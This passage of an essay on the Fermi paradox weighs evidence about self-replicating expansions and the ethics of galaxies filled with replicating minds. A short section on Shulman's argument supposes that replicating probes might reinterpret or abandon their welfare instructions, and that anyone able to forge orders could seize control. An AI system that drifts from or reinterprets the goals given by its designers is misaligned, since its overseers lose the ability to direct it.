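X × [(R + d)⁴ − R⁴ − d⁴] / R⁴

Here R is the distance the oldest front has traveled, and d is D minus the distance a front advances in the time light takes to cross D. If D is 300 million light-years and fronts move at 0.1c, d is 270 million light-years and the average is about 3X.

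If expansions have filled half the universe, X is 0.69 and the observer should see about two fronts on average, with a 13 percent chance of seeing none. If they have filled 99.9 percent, the average rises to about 20 fronts and the chance of seeing none falls to around one in a billion. The surveys are therefore strong evidence against slow, energy-intensive expansions having filled nearly all of the universe, much weaker evidence against their having filled half, and almost no evidence against smaller fractions.

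### How much of the Solar System has anyone searched?

A probe could also have come here without transforming anything. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, asked how confident we can be that no probe between one and ten meters across is here now, leaving out any that someone has deliberately hidden. They started from even odds. If a search has covered a share s of some region closely enough to notice a probe, and has found nothing, the probability that the region contains none is

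1 / (2 − s)

They put s at between 0.7 and 1 for Earth, at most 0.5 for the Moon, at most 0.1 for Mars, and a thousandth or less for the asteroid belt and everything farther out. The probability that the Moon is empty is then at most about two in three. For the asteroid belt, it is still one in two, because almost nobody has looked there.

The pictures have improved since then. Henrique, Sheikh and Fields report in *Solar System Surface Technosignatures* (2026) that a NASA orbiter has taken more than two million detailed images of the Moon, and another has taken over 92,000 of Mars, at best showing details 30 centimeters across. Software that searches lunar images for anything unusual has already picked out the Apollo 17 lander. Artificial structures on a body without weather or moving plates could last hundreds of millions of years. But according to Henrique and colleagues, nobody has yet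 used these images to set a numerical limit on how many artifacts there could be, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) lists a systematic search of the lunar images as future work. Astronomers have also looked for probes at the Lagrange points, where the gravity of two bodies lets a third keep its position relative to them. They found none, though *A glint in the eye* (2021) describes the search as partial.

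The gaps in our searches weaken the Hart-Tipler argument, which assumes that we would have noticed the probes. We could easily have missed a machine that mined one small asteroid, launched a few copies and wore out a hundred million years ago. The gaps matter less for an expansionist intelligence, because we probably wouldn't exist if one had come here.

Ellery proposes looking for traces of industry. He doubts that anyone could tell a mined asteroid from a naturally altered one, so he would start with the Moon. If a probe built nuclear reactors there, their waste should have changed the local ratio of thorium to certain isotopes of neodymium and barium, which form when uranium splits. A geologist could look for that change without knowing the probe's purpose.

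Ellery's other suggestion is that a probe might have compensated for the material it took by burying a gift on the Moon, where only a species with fairly advanced technology could find it. He thinks the obvious gift would be a universal constructor like the one in von Neumann's design. This suggestion depends entirely on the probe's goals.

### Would we see it coming?

The signs of an expansion travel at the speed of light, and the expansion itself is slower. If it starts at a distance D and its front moves at speed u, the light from the start arrives after D/c years and the front after D/u. The warning time is the difference:

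W = D × (1/u − 1/c)

Leaving out the expansion of space, that gives these times:

| Distance to the start | 0.1c | 0.5c | 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years | 22.5 million years | 2.5 million | 25,000 |
| 300 million light-years | 2.7 billion | 300 million | 3 million |
| 1 billion light-years | 9 billion | 1 billion | 10 million |

A front moving at 0.1c from a billion light-years away would be visible before it reached us for twice as long as the Earth has existed. A front moving at 0.99c would arrive only about ten million years after its first light. It would appear to cross the billion light-years in that time, at 99 times the speed of light, because light that leaves the front later has less distance to travel.

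The chance of seeing any expansion therefore depends strongly on speed. In the hand calculation, the average number in view anywhere in the sky, for an observer whom none has reached, is

X × [(c/u)³ − 1]

In a half-filled universe, a surviving observer would have on average about 690 expansions in view if the fronts moved at 0.1c, about five at 0.5c and 0.02 at 0.99c. So nearly every surviving observer would see a quiet sky if the fronts were very fast. If they were slow, hundreds of expansions would be in view, although most would be billions of light-years beyond the galaxies in the detailed surveys.

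All of this assumes that transformed galaxies look different from untouched ones. In the preprint *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026), an independent researcher, argues that they might not. He considers civilizations whose artificial intelligence can run and expand industry in space with little help. He argues that sending probes would take so few resources, and insure so well against disaster, that some of these civilizations would certainly do it. But he expects careful machines to copy themselves slowly, keep archives and biological samples, and use very little power.

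Ivliev considers a ten-kilogram probe traveling at 1% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometer of perfectly efficient solar panels near Earth could collect in nine hours. One launch a year would send probes to 10,000 nearby stars in 10,000 years. If each probe then made two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion sites within a few million years.

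He concludes that no old civilization of this kind has arisen within reach of us, because even quiet probes should have left something here. That conclusion is premature. If people have searched a thousandth or less of the likely hiding places beyond Mars, the absence of known artifacts is very weak evidence that there are none. Quiet probes that left planets alone wouldn't transform a galaxy, so the hypothesis is more relevant to whether we are alone than to whether other galaxies are lifeless.

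### An untouched galaxy is the only kind we could have found

The observation that seems hardest to dispute is that nobody has overrun the Milky Way. But it is subject to an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only places with observers can be observed from within. No new species evolves in a transformed galaxy to notice the change. Wright and colleagues pointed out in their first paper that our existence might be possible only in an "empty" galaxy, even if advanced civilizations are common elsewhere.

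How much this weakens the evidence depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which is disputed. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. The self-indication assumption also weights each possible universe by its number of observers, on the grounds that we were more likely to exist in a universe with more of them.

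We can compare two possible universes of 1,000 galaxies each, which we consider equally likely at first. In the open universe, no expansion has ever started. In the filled universe, expansions have transformed 900 galaxies. In both, a civilization like ours arises in one of every 100 untouched galaxies, so the open universe has ten such civilizations and the filled universe has one.

Under self-sampling, our untouched galaxy favors neither universe, because every civilization in both would find its own galaxy untouched. Under self-indication, the open universe becomes ten times as likely, because it has ten times as many civilizations. Ignoring the selection effect would also give ten to one, since a random galaxy is certain to be untouched in the open universe but has only a one in ten chance of being untouched in the filled one. Accounting for the selection effect therefore changes the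 result only under self-sampling, where it removes all the force of the evidence.

The first result also depends on who counts as an observer. If each transformed galaxy holds a population of replicating minds, and each population counts as one more civilization, the filled universe has 901 civilizations, and only one lives in an untouched galaxy. Self-sampling then favors the open universe by 901 to one, because in the filled universe we would have only a 1 in 901 chance of being that civilization. Self-indication still gives ten to one, because the extra weight the filled universe gets for having 901 civilizations cancels that 1 in 901 chance.

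### Kipping's 63 percent

Kipping excludes such minds by assuming that transformed galaxies contain no observers of our kind. He then reaches the same result about self-sampling for real universes. In an infinite universe, gaps remain even if expansions have filled 99.999 percent of it, and everyone like us will live in a gap, so our existence alone is compatible with any fraction having been filled.

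For self-indication he needs the number of observers at each spawn rate λ. He assumes that observers arise in proportion to expansions, since the same conditions lead to both, and that only untouched galaxies produce them. The untouched fraction is e^(−kλ), so the number of observers is proportional to

λ × e^(−kλ)

If λ is very low, few civilizations ever arise. If it is very high, there is hardly anywhere left for them. The slope of this expression is e^(−kλ) × (1 − kλ), which is zero when kλ = 1. At that point, the filled fraction is 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent. On either side, the weight falls off like this:

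| kλ | Galaxies transformed | Weight compared with the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 9% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.1% |

A best estimate depends on how likely each rate seemed beforehand as well as on Kipping's weight, so the peak alone doesn't determine it. If every order of magnitude of λ started out equally likely, as in Olson and Ord's approach, multiplying by Kipping's weight makes every filled fraction between 0 and 100 percent equally likely. The chance that between 1 and 99 percent of galaxies are transformed is then 98 percent, up from about 2 percent under the starting assumption.

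The result depends heavily on the assumption that observers arise in proportion to expansions. λ is the product of C, how often civilizations arise, and q, the share of them that expand. Kipping in effect treats q as fixed and C as unknown. If instead we knew C and were unsure about q, the number of observers would be proportional to e^(−kCq), which is greatest when q is zero. Self-indication would then favor universes where nobody expands. We seem to know at least as little about q as about C, so the 63 percent figure is better understood as the result of one modeling choice than as an estimate of the real universe.

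Kipping also thinks self-indication gives some indirect support to the idea that such expansions happen. Without them, the assumption would favor a universe crowded with civilizations, which seems to conflict with our failure to detect any. Something must be keeping their numbers down, and destructive expansions would do it, though he grants that other causes could too. There may also be little to explain, since civilizations that stay home could be common without our noticing, because radio searches have covered only a tiny part of the possibilities.

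Some philosophers would count moments of experience instead of observers, which gives more weight to universes whose civilizations have longer to exist. Kipping makes a rough attempt at this by multiplying the spawn rate, λ, by the time expanding civilizations take to fill half the universe. In a matter-dominated universe, that time shrinks in proportion to 1/√λ, so the product still increases with λ. This weighting would favor universes that produce many civilizations and then fill quickly. If we live in one, other civilizations exist, but the sky may not stay quiet for long. Kipping warns that a proper calculation would have to include the lifetimes of stars and civilizations.

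### Does the low rate need an explanation?

Kipping sees a fine-tuning problem in how rare these expansions must be. For fronts near the speed of light, he puts the highest spawn rate compatible with our existence at about 10^-20 per star per billion years. At 0.1c, the limit is about a thousand times higher. He compares this with the cosmological constant, which sets how fast the expansion of the universe speeds up. The constant is about 10^-120 of the value expected from quantum theory, and we could not exist if it were much larger. Steven Weinberg used that fact in 1987 to predict a small positive value, and observations later agreed. Kipping stresses that only the form of the argument is similar, because the spawn rate isn't a constant of nature.

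A small spawn rate also needs less explaining. It is the product of many separate chances, from the origin of life to a successful launch, and several small chances easily multiply to less than 10^-20. A rate of 10^-50 would leave us just as safe, so the rate doesn't have to fall in a narrow range near the limit unless self-indication, combined with Kipping's assumption, favors a higher rate.

In an earlier paper with Geraint Lewis, Kipping argued that the universe is probably either crowded or nearly empty, because a half-full one would need a delicate balance. He doesn't think that argument carries over directly, because the full universe in that paper was full of observers, while one overrun by a self-replicating intelligence would have almost none.

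### Are we early?

The best-known model of this kind gives a filled fraction close to Kipping's by a different method. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Robin Hanson and colleagues started by asking why we appeared so early. They described "grabby" civilizations, which keep expanding, visibly change the space they take and prevent new civilizations from arising there.

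The puzzle depends on the idea of hard steps, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced. A hard step is an evolutionary change so unlikely that it would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If intelligence requires n of them in order, the chance that a planet has completed them all by time t grows as

tⁿ

If intelligent life requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce it. Small red stars can shine for trillions of years, so if their planets remain habitable, most intelligent life should appear around them in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculated that more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

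Their explanation is a deadline. If grabby civilizations will fill the universe long before those red stars die, new species have to arise early or not at all, and our date is unremarkable. The model has three inputs:

1. The number of hard steps, which they estimated from the history of life on Earth.
2. The overall rate at which grabby civilizations appear, which they set by assuming that our date is typical of the dates when such civilizations arise.
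3. The speed of expansion, which has to be a large fraction of the speed of light, because otherwise we would probably see enormous transformed regions in the sky.

The second input applies something like self-sampling to dates, and the third reverses the warning-time argument. With these inputs, grabby civilizations would now control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expanded, they might meet a grabby civilization in 200 million to two billion years.

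The model is also discouraging for anyone searching for signals from other civilizations. If grabby civilizations develop from quiet ones, fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations must become grabby for us to expect that even one other quiet civilization has ever been active in our galaxy.

### The dispute over hard steps

If there were no hard steps, the model would lose its main evidence. Daniel Mills, Jason Wright of the Ĝ survey and two colleagues challenged the idea of hard steps in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025). They argue that the timing of major evolutionary changes may have depended on when Earth became suitable for them, rather than on luck. Animals like us need plenty of oxygen, for example, and the atmosphere lacked it for most of Earth's history. Once conditions allowed each change, it may have followed fairly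 quickly.

Carter's supporters often point to evolutionary changes that seem to have happened only once, such as the origin of complex cells. Mills and colleagues reply that some of these may have happened several times, with all but one lineage dying out without a trace. In other cases, the first species to make the change may have filled the niche and kept later ones from repeating it.

On this account, a longer-lived planet doesn't automatically have a million times the chance, so we may be neither early nor late. Grabby civilizations could still exist, but the date when we appeared would no longer be a reason to believe in them. Kipping says the challenge has reduced the model's impact. His own model avoids the issue because it assumes no law for how evolution proceeds.

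The challenge doesn't prove that every step was easy. However unlikely the steps were, we would find that all of them succeeded on Earth, because nobody evolves on a planet where one failed. The origin of life could be extremely improbable even if everything after it happened on a schedule set by oxygen and climate. Ellery adds that the challenge concerns biological evolution and doesn't apply to technological obstacles a species might meet later. Those could still explain why few civilizations expand, but they wouldn't make the date we appeared look early.

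### What survives both assumptions

Kipping's limit of one expansion per 100,000 galaxies holds only if our untouched galaxy counts as evidence against a universe that is 99.9 percent full. It counts as such evidence under self-indication. If we apply his weight and start by treating every order of magnitude of λ as equally likely, the chance that more than 99.9 percent of the universe is full is one in a thousand. Under self-sampling, if we count only observers like us, our existence alone sets no limit.

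That disagreement hardly matters for slow expansions that use a lot of starlight, because we can look for them directly. If they had nearly filled the universe, even observers in the last untouched gaps should see transformed galaxies all around them. The infrared surveys have found no convincing example, so a nearly full universe is very unlikely under either assumption. A half-filled one remains possible, although the surveys are some evidence against it.

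If expansions are fast or dim, most surviving observers would see a sky like ours, so our conclusion depends on whether we assume self-sampling or self-indication. Under self-sampling, our prior beliefs don't change. Self-indication favors a partly filled universe if the main uncertainty is how often civilizations arise. If the main uncertainty is how often they expand, it favors a universe with few expansions.

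## Would a galaxy filled with replicating minds be a loss?

A transformed galaxy may contain no minds, or far more than would have evolved there. Whether the change was a loss depends on what the expansion destroyed and what took its place.

### What an expansion could destroy

An expansion could kill existing life. Earth is the only known living world, and any others in the galaxy may have nothing larger than microbes. According to Santa Clara University, the planetary scientist Chris McKay thinks that even microbes have value in themselves, though he admits that the idea is more nebulous for them than for larger creatures. He adds that alien microbes might prove useful in ways nobody can foresee.

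Replicating minds that filled the galaxy could also prevent life that would have arisen later. Nobody knows how much life that would be. Suppose that, in a galaxy left alone, one star in 1,000 had a planet with ten billion people on it at any given time. With 100 billion stars, that comes to 10^18 people, which is probably a generous estimate. If life is as rare as Hart and Tipler believed, the number is close to zero.

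Finally, it could mine, cover or dismantle worlds that have never had life and never will. This matters only to people who think a lifeless world can be worth preserving.

### How many minds the stars could support

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many people could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He put the number of stars at 10^13. From published designs for planet-sized computers, he took it that each star could power 10^42 operations a second, and he assumed that simulating a human brain takes at most 10^17. The supercluster could then support

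10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38 minds

at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster costs 10^38 lives. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom also gave a figure for ordinary bodies. With ten billion people around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23, and each second of delay would cost more than ten trillion lives.

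The Milky Way has about a hundredth as many stars, so the same method gives 10^36 simulated minds or 10^21 biological people. Stars could plausibly power the larger number, which works out to 10^25 minds per star. A star like the Sun would supply each mind with 38 watts, about twice what a human brain uses, so the computers could be less efficient than brains, although most stars are dimmer than the Sun. It is more doubtful whether the simulated people would feel anything.

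These numbers seem to favor expanding as fast as possible, but Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. If a settled galaxy stays usable for T years, a delay of D years loses a share D/T of its value. Lowering the risk of never settling it by r saves a share r. The two are equal when

D = r × T

If T is a billion years, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to ten million years. This figure hardly changes if we account for the shrinking reachable universe, because about 50 million years would pass before 1 percent of the galaxies moved out of reach.

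Bostrom defines an existential risk as anything that would permanently and drastically reduce what life from Earth could become. Besides extinction, that would include a galaxy full of machines that feel nothing. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers usually use his phrase "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from a failed or flawed expansion, not a late one.

### The same number with the opposite sign

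Ellery argues optimistically that if every human life is a good, then expanding the human species increases good, "in whatever form that may be." Bostrom likewise assumed that the lives would be worth living. He called this a weak assumption, because a civilization able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least minimally decent conditions. But a machine that spreads for its own reasons might have no interest in how its copies feel, even if it could provide those conditions.

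Suppose an expansion has a chance g of filling the galaxy with N good lives and a chance b of filling it with N lives that are equally bad. The expected result, counted in good lives, is

N × (g − b)

If the chance of a good life (g) is 50 percent and the chance of a miserable one (b) is 49 percent, filling the Milky Way with 10^36 minds is worth as much as 10^34 good lives. If the two chances are swapped, it is as bad as 10^34 miserable lives. Increasing the number of minds (N) makes the gain or loss larger but doesn't help us tell which it would be.

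People who hold what philosophers call a person-affecting view think that those who never exist lose nothing, so they would not see a missing population of 10^36 as a tragedy. Bostrom calculated that, for them, human extinction would be bad mainly because it would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, which puts it in the same range as world poverty and disease. He thought they might still care about expansion if anyone now alive had even a small chance of living to enjoy it, and would then want it to come soon as well as safely.

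### Three galaxies and four views

Consider three ways the galaxy could fill up. The replicators might have no experiences, they might have rich and good lives, or they might suffer. Four common views of what matters give these verdicts:

| View | No experience | Good lives | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | Loss of any happiness that would have been here | Enormous gain | Enormous loss |
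| Preference | Same, unless goals count without feelings | Enormous gain | Usually a loss |
| Perfectionist | Loss, unless unconscious achievement counts | Gain, smaller if the minds are alike | Depends on what they achieve |
| Nature-respecting | Loss | Loss, perhaps partly offset | Loss |

Hedonists care only about how good or bad experiences feel, so to them a galaxy of unfeeling machines is neither good nor bad in itself. The loss is the happiness that would otherwise have existed, minus the suffering. If most animals' lives contain more pain than pleasure, a hedonist may even have to call the change an improvement. If the replicators have good lives, the gain far outweighs everything else. In the generous example, a natural galaxy held 10^18 people, and happy replicators could match that with one part in 10^18 of the galaxy's computing power, as long as simulated minds can be happy.

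On a preference view, outcomes are better when beings get what they want. An unfeeling probe built to copy itself succeeds billions of times, but whether that success matters depends on whether its goal is the right kind of desire. Persson (2019), in *Ethics for an Uninhabited Planet*, argues that it isn't, because we can have duties only to something with interests, and having interests requires a point of view from which things can go better or worse. He sees no reason to deny moral standing to machines that have feelings, even if they are not alive. A creature in pain normally wants the pain to stop, but someone could design a mind that hurts all the time and still wants, above all, to keep copying itself. On a strict preference view its life would be a success, which seems a good reason to doubt that view.

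Perfectionists value things like knowledge, art, friendship and character. Bostrom points out that his conclusion doesn't depend on hedonism, since perfectionists would also see a great loss if nobody existed to have these things. He concedes that if variety is part of what matters, each additional mind may add less. A galaxy of 10^36 nearly identical minds might then be worth little more than one good planet.

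The replicators' feelings matter much less to someone who values natural places in themselves, because all three galaxies have lost the same planets. This is the only one of the four views on which even the happy galaxy is a loss.

### Does competition favor joyless machines?

Bostrom was more pessimistic about which of these galaxies to expect. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he argued that evolution might keep producing complex and intelligent things while eliminating everything we care about.

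In one of his scenarios, people who have copied their minds into computers save money by handing some of their thinking to specialized programs, which do it better. They hand over more and more, until all that remains is a technologically advanced economy of efficient programs, with no conscious people in it.

In the other scenario, the workers may be conscious but have no fun. Humor, music, play and romance take time and energy. Bostrom suggested that these behaviors survived in humans partly because they advertise health and intelligence to possible mates and allies. If future minds could inspect one another directly, they would not need to advertise. Minds that spent all their time and energy on work and growth would then outcompete those that kept some for fun.

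Colonies expanding through space would also compete in the race for empty stars that Hanson described, and a colony that paused to build concert halls would launch its next ships later. Bostrom proposed a single authority strong enough to change the terms of competition, for instance by taxing minds that do nothing but grow. To work across a galaxy, that authority would have to travel with the ships.

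### Spread first, live well later

The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that this pessimism about the stars was mistaken. He imagined two civilizations that begin expanding near each other at about the same time, in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians, named after the Greek word for flourishing, want to turn star systems into homes for many happy people. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as they can, and they create little welfare, or even create misery. If the Locusts always win, nobody can do much about it. If the two split the universe evenly, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

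Shulman expected close to an even split, because the Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy. The Eudaimonians spread at nearly full speed until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can, and only then turn to making people happy. Until then, their probes carry nothing extra except the instruction to make people happy later.

He estimated how much that would slow the expansion. A probe needs star maps, engineering knowledge and software, perhaps many exabytes (billions of gigabytes) in all. Instructions about welfare might add a billionth to that. They could even be a short command to obey further orders that follow behind the front. Memory is only a small part of a probe, which also needs engines, shielding and tools, so the extra load might slow the expansion by only one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had traveled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would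 be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

A little luck or an early start would make up for that. At half the speed of light, a Eudaimonian probe that left one week before its rival would still be ahead after nine billion light-years. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that a probe launched at that speed can coast only about four billion light-years.

The argument depends on the limit on distance, because the real race ends before a handicap of one part in a trillion can matter. In a universe with endless empty space, even that handicap would eventually be fatal. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Locusts would be a trillion light-years ahead and would have surrounded their rivals.

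The remaining loss is the resources both sides use up on the way. Locusts would take apart whole solar systems to build rockets with a tiny chance of reaching the front, and the Eudaimonians would have to do some of this too to keep up. But Shulman pointed out that the reason to do this fades as the universe fills, because there are fewer places left to win. Nobody who cares about welfare would burn the last stars reached, since there would be nothing left to race for.

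How much this saves depends on when the racers stop burning what they reach. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so if they burned everything within half the final radius, they would have used an eighth of what they reached, or 73 percent if they continued to 90 percent of the radius.

### What the plan requires

Hanson's essay on the frontier discusses colonists who stay behind and use what they have. He agreed that the plan could work for anyone who controlled a large share of the early front, but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

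A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so a colony that waited to live well until probes reached the farthest galaxies would also lose much of that light. But it can start living well once it is too far behind the front to help, and small red stars will shine for trillions of years anyway.

Keeping the goal intact is harder. During the race, a Eudaimonian probe does exactly what a Locust does, so its plans for later hardly affect how fast it spreads. Selection therefore does little to remove the instruction to create welfare, but it also does nothing to preserve it, because a probe that lost the instruction would spread just as well. Features that no longer help an organism tend to decay, as the eyes of cave fish have.

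The redundant copies and error-correcting codes that Shulman relied on should protect a fixed instruction from random damage. They would not stop a replicating mind from reinterpreting the instruction, or from deciding after a billion years of racing that it wants to race. If the plan says only to obey orders arriving from behind, anyone who can forge those orders can decide how the galaxy is used.

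The Eudaimonians may also have to defend themselves, since the neighboring Locusts can keep building weapons when the Eudaimonians turn to making people happy. If attackers usually win, the Eudaimonians must keep devoting their resources to weapons forever, as the Locusts do, or lose everything. Shulman thought the distances between stars would help the defender. He conceded that the need for defense could disrupt very long-term plans, such as using a star's energy slowly over trillions of years, but a colony in danger could at least use its resources quickly. If defense works but takes 99 percent of all resources, a galaxy that could have supported 10^36 good lives still supports 10^34.

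A commenter on Shulman's argument suggested that the probes themselves might suffer. If each probe that ran out of energy felt something like starvation, the misery of the expansion might outweigh the happiness that followed. Shulman replied that probes consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation, while a settled system could use its resources to run minds. Most of the total happiness and suffering would therefore probably come after the race, if the race ends.

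He also expected that people would more readily support a project that promised something they valued than one that just made more probes. That may be true of a large public effort, but it is less reassuring if, as Olson fears, a small secretive group makes the first launch. Shulman's argument shows that a good expansion can compete with a bad one from an equal start, but if only the Locusts launch, there will be no good expansion to claim a share of the galaxy.

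It also doesn't fully answer Bostrom's 2004 paper, because minds that share a star can keep competing for its energy after the race for territory ends. Those that waste the least may still displace the others. To prevent that, each settled system would need the kind of authority Bostrom had in mind, though it would have to govern only one star instead of 100 billion.

### Consciousness as the only source of purpose

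Wiley (2015) bases the value of minds on purpose instead of happiness. In *Mind Uploading and The Question of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, he takes it as an axiom that only consciousness can give anything a purpose, so a galaxy that no conscious being lives in or influences has none. He thinks intelligence is so rare that humanity may be almost solely responsible for purpose in the Milky Way. Since a single disaster could wipe out a species confined to one planetary system, he concludes that we have to spread to other stars, and that this will be far easier for minds that run on computers. He would rather send copies of human minds than artificial ones, because artificial minds would not carry anyone's identity forward.

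That essay is a shortened version of a paper that Wiley (2018) published in full three years later. The full paper is more modest, claiming only that if the universe has a purpose, consciousness must be part of it. This is easier to accept but implies less. If purpose needs conscious beings, one inhabited world might be enough for the whole galaxy, and filling the other stars would only guard against losing that world.

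The argument clearly implies that unfeeling replicators would leave the galaxy as purposeless as before. It is harder to apply to replicators that suffer, because they are conscious too, and the axiom doesn't make a miserable mind a worse source of purpose than a happy one. Wiley needs a further premise about which experiences are worth having.

Wiley accepts that the last conscious being will probably die one day, and he borrows Albert Camus's advice to face the absence of ultimate meaning without giving in to despair. He would keep consciousness going for as long as physics allows and leave the question of its purpose to later thinkers.

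### The claim of lifeless worlds

Bostrom opens his paper with suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms." The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston would object to the word "empty." In *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System*, Rolston (1986) writes that lifeless worlds "are not places that failed." He argues that we shouldn't condemn Mars for not being Earth, just as nobody condemns a rock for not being a tree. He values "formed integrity", the distinct structure and history that natural processes have given a place.

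Rolston would protect only certain kinds of places. Some are distinctive enough to deserve a proper name, are rare extremes such as ice volcanoes, or record a long history. Others are very beautiful, change how people see the universe, or are places where nature is still active or might one day produce life. On the Moon, he might let engineers simulate a nuclear meltdown in Mare Imbrium, a lava plain, but not in the great rayed crater Tycho. He also thinks minds are a lofty product of the natural creativity that made these places, so he accepts some exploration and even exploitation.

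Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. The philosopher Ian Stoner starts from an experience he thinks nearly everyone has had. His was being dazzled by the white gypsum dunes of New Mexico, which are stark and appear lifeless. Robert Sparrow argued in 1999 that remaking a planet reveals a fault in the person who would do it. Reason's *Does Mars Have Rights?* quotes him as calling such a project "arrogant vandalism" that shows hubris and a blindness to beauty. York (2005), in *Toward a Martian Land Ethic*, argues that if our duties to nature on Earth don't rest on self-interest, limiting them to Earth is arbitrary. The land ethic treats soil, water and living things as a community deserving respect, and York admits that including lifeless worlds could make it less persuasive to the public.

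Persson doubts that we owe anything to the worlds themselves. He argues that a piece of granite has no point of view, so any preference between leaving it where it is and making it into a statue must be someone else's. He also rejects Alan Marshall's argument that, since people have extended moral concern from the men of their own community to women, foreigners and animals, they should go on to include plants, microbes and finally rocks. Persson replies that there were good reasons for each earlier extension, and that this one would need its own.

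But Persson thinks people can value a lifeless planet for its own sake, and can value the spread of life in the same way. He suggests two ways to resolve the conflict between these values. One is to count how many sentient beings hold each value and how much it matters to them. In a galaxy of replicating minds, that would let an expansionist win by making more minds that share its values. The other is to settle some places and leave others alone, which Persson thinks may be more likely to work.

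How much compromise is needed depends on what the replicators build. Freitas's probes could make 40,000 copies from a small moon and leave almost all of its mass behind. Supporting 10^25 minds around a star would probably mean dismantling planets to collect its light, so the happy galaxy with the most people would also have the fewest untouched worlds. Reserving one star in ten would reduce a population of 10^36 by 10^35. A hedonist who simply adds up happiness would be appalled to lose that many people for the sake of untouched worlds, while Rolston might think a tenth far too little. The reserve would last only if somebody kept out every probe that didn't recognize it.

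## Is it parochial to want this galaxy preserved?

Anyone who sets aside stars in the Milky Way has to explain why this galaxy is worth the effort. According to Centauri Dreams, probes could already have overrun other galaxies. If they have, worrying about this one can look like caring only about our own home.

The charge of parochialism could mean that one galaxy is too small a part of the universe to matter, that somebody else would fill it if we didn't, or that caring most about one's own kind and place is a bias. Answering one of these objections does little to answer the others.

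### One galaxy in 120 billion

At the density Kipping assumes, the observable universe has about 120 billion galaxies, so the Milky Way is roughly eight trillionths of it. On views that add up value, this share doesn't affect how much losing the galaxy matters. If the good in all other galaxies comes to B, and the good this one could hold comes to V, losing it lowers the total from B + V to B. The loss is V, however large B is. Similarly, a child who drowns loses as much in a city of ten million as in a village of ten.

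In an infinite universe, the total value may be infinite whether or not this galaxy is preserved, so we can't compare the two outcomes by subtracting one total from the other. But we can still compare them place by place. If they are alike everywhere else and one is better here, that seems enough to prefer it.

Smallness matters more on other views. Suppose what counts is how well off minds are on average. If N minds elsewhere have an average welfare of a, and this galaxy would add n minds with an average of w, the overall average changes by

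n × (w − a) / (N + n)

When N is enormous, the change in the average is tiny. But N + n is then almost the same whatever we do, so the best option is still the one that adds the most welfare above a. The average view therefore ranks our options much as an additive view would, except that a life counts as a gain only if it is better than the average elsewhere. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* calls the N minds a "background population", which could include faraway aliens and past animals on Earth. It argues that the case for avoiding existential catastrophe thus depends less on an additive view than it seems to.

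The average view, though, has the odd consequence that preserving our galaxy could make the universe worse even if everyone in the galaxy were happy. If minds elsewhere average 8 on some scale of welfare and ours would average 6, preserving our galaxy lowers the overall average. Many philosophers count this as an objection to the view.

Someone who values variety may care less about another good galaxy if it resembles the rest. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* describes Saturationism, a view in which the philosopher Will MacAskill imagines a map of all possible kinds of experience, with joy in one region and awe in another. If experiences counted only when they filled new regions of the map, a galaxy of familiar joys would add almost nothing. In an infinite universe, every kind of experience may already exist somewhere.

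Cosmos Institute argues that people discover what is worth caring about by living their lives, and that no planner can assemble that knowledge for them. If so, nobody can tell in advance whether the inhabitants of this galaxy would merely repeat what others had found, which is a reason to preserve it.

Some people also think that each additional good galaxy is worth less than the one before. They might prefer one good galaxy for certain to a 10 percent chance of fifteen, even though the gamble yields 1.5 galaxies on average. Suppose n good galaxies are worth √n in total. The gamble is then worth about 0.39, and the certain galaxy is worth 1. By the same rule, one more good galaxy adds 1 if there are no others, 0.05 if there are already 99, and 0.0005 if there are already a million.

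Here smallness is a real objection only if the other galaxies are good, since lifeless ones don't use up any of the value. And if someone applies the rule only to what their own actions bring about, happy lives in Andromeda that they had no part in don't count toward the total.

### Would someone else fill it anyway?

Suppose our descendants would make something worth V out of this galaxy. If they never do, there is a chance q that others take it, and what they do with it is worth r times as much as our use. Otherwise it stays empty, which for now counts as zero. Without us, the galaxy is worth qrV on average. The counterfactual value of our future here, meaning the difference it makes, is therefore

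V − qrV = V(1 − qr)

Here are some cases:

| Chance that others take the galaxy (q) | Worth of their use compared with ours (r) | Counterfactual value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6V |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1V |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.25V |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.35V |

If good neighbors would almost certainly come, the loss from our absence is only a tenth of V. But if the likely neighbors would fill the galaxy with misery, our presence is worth more than V because it also keeps them out.

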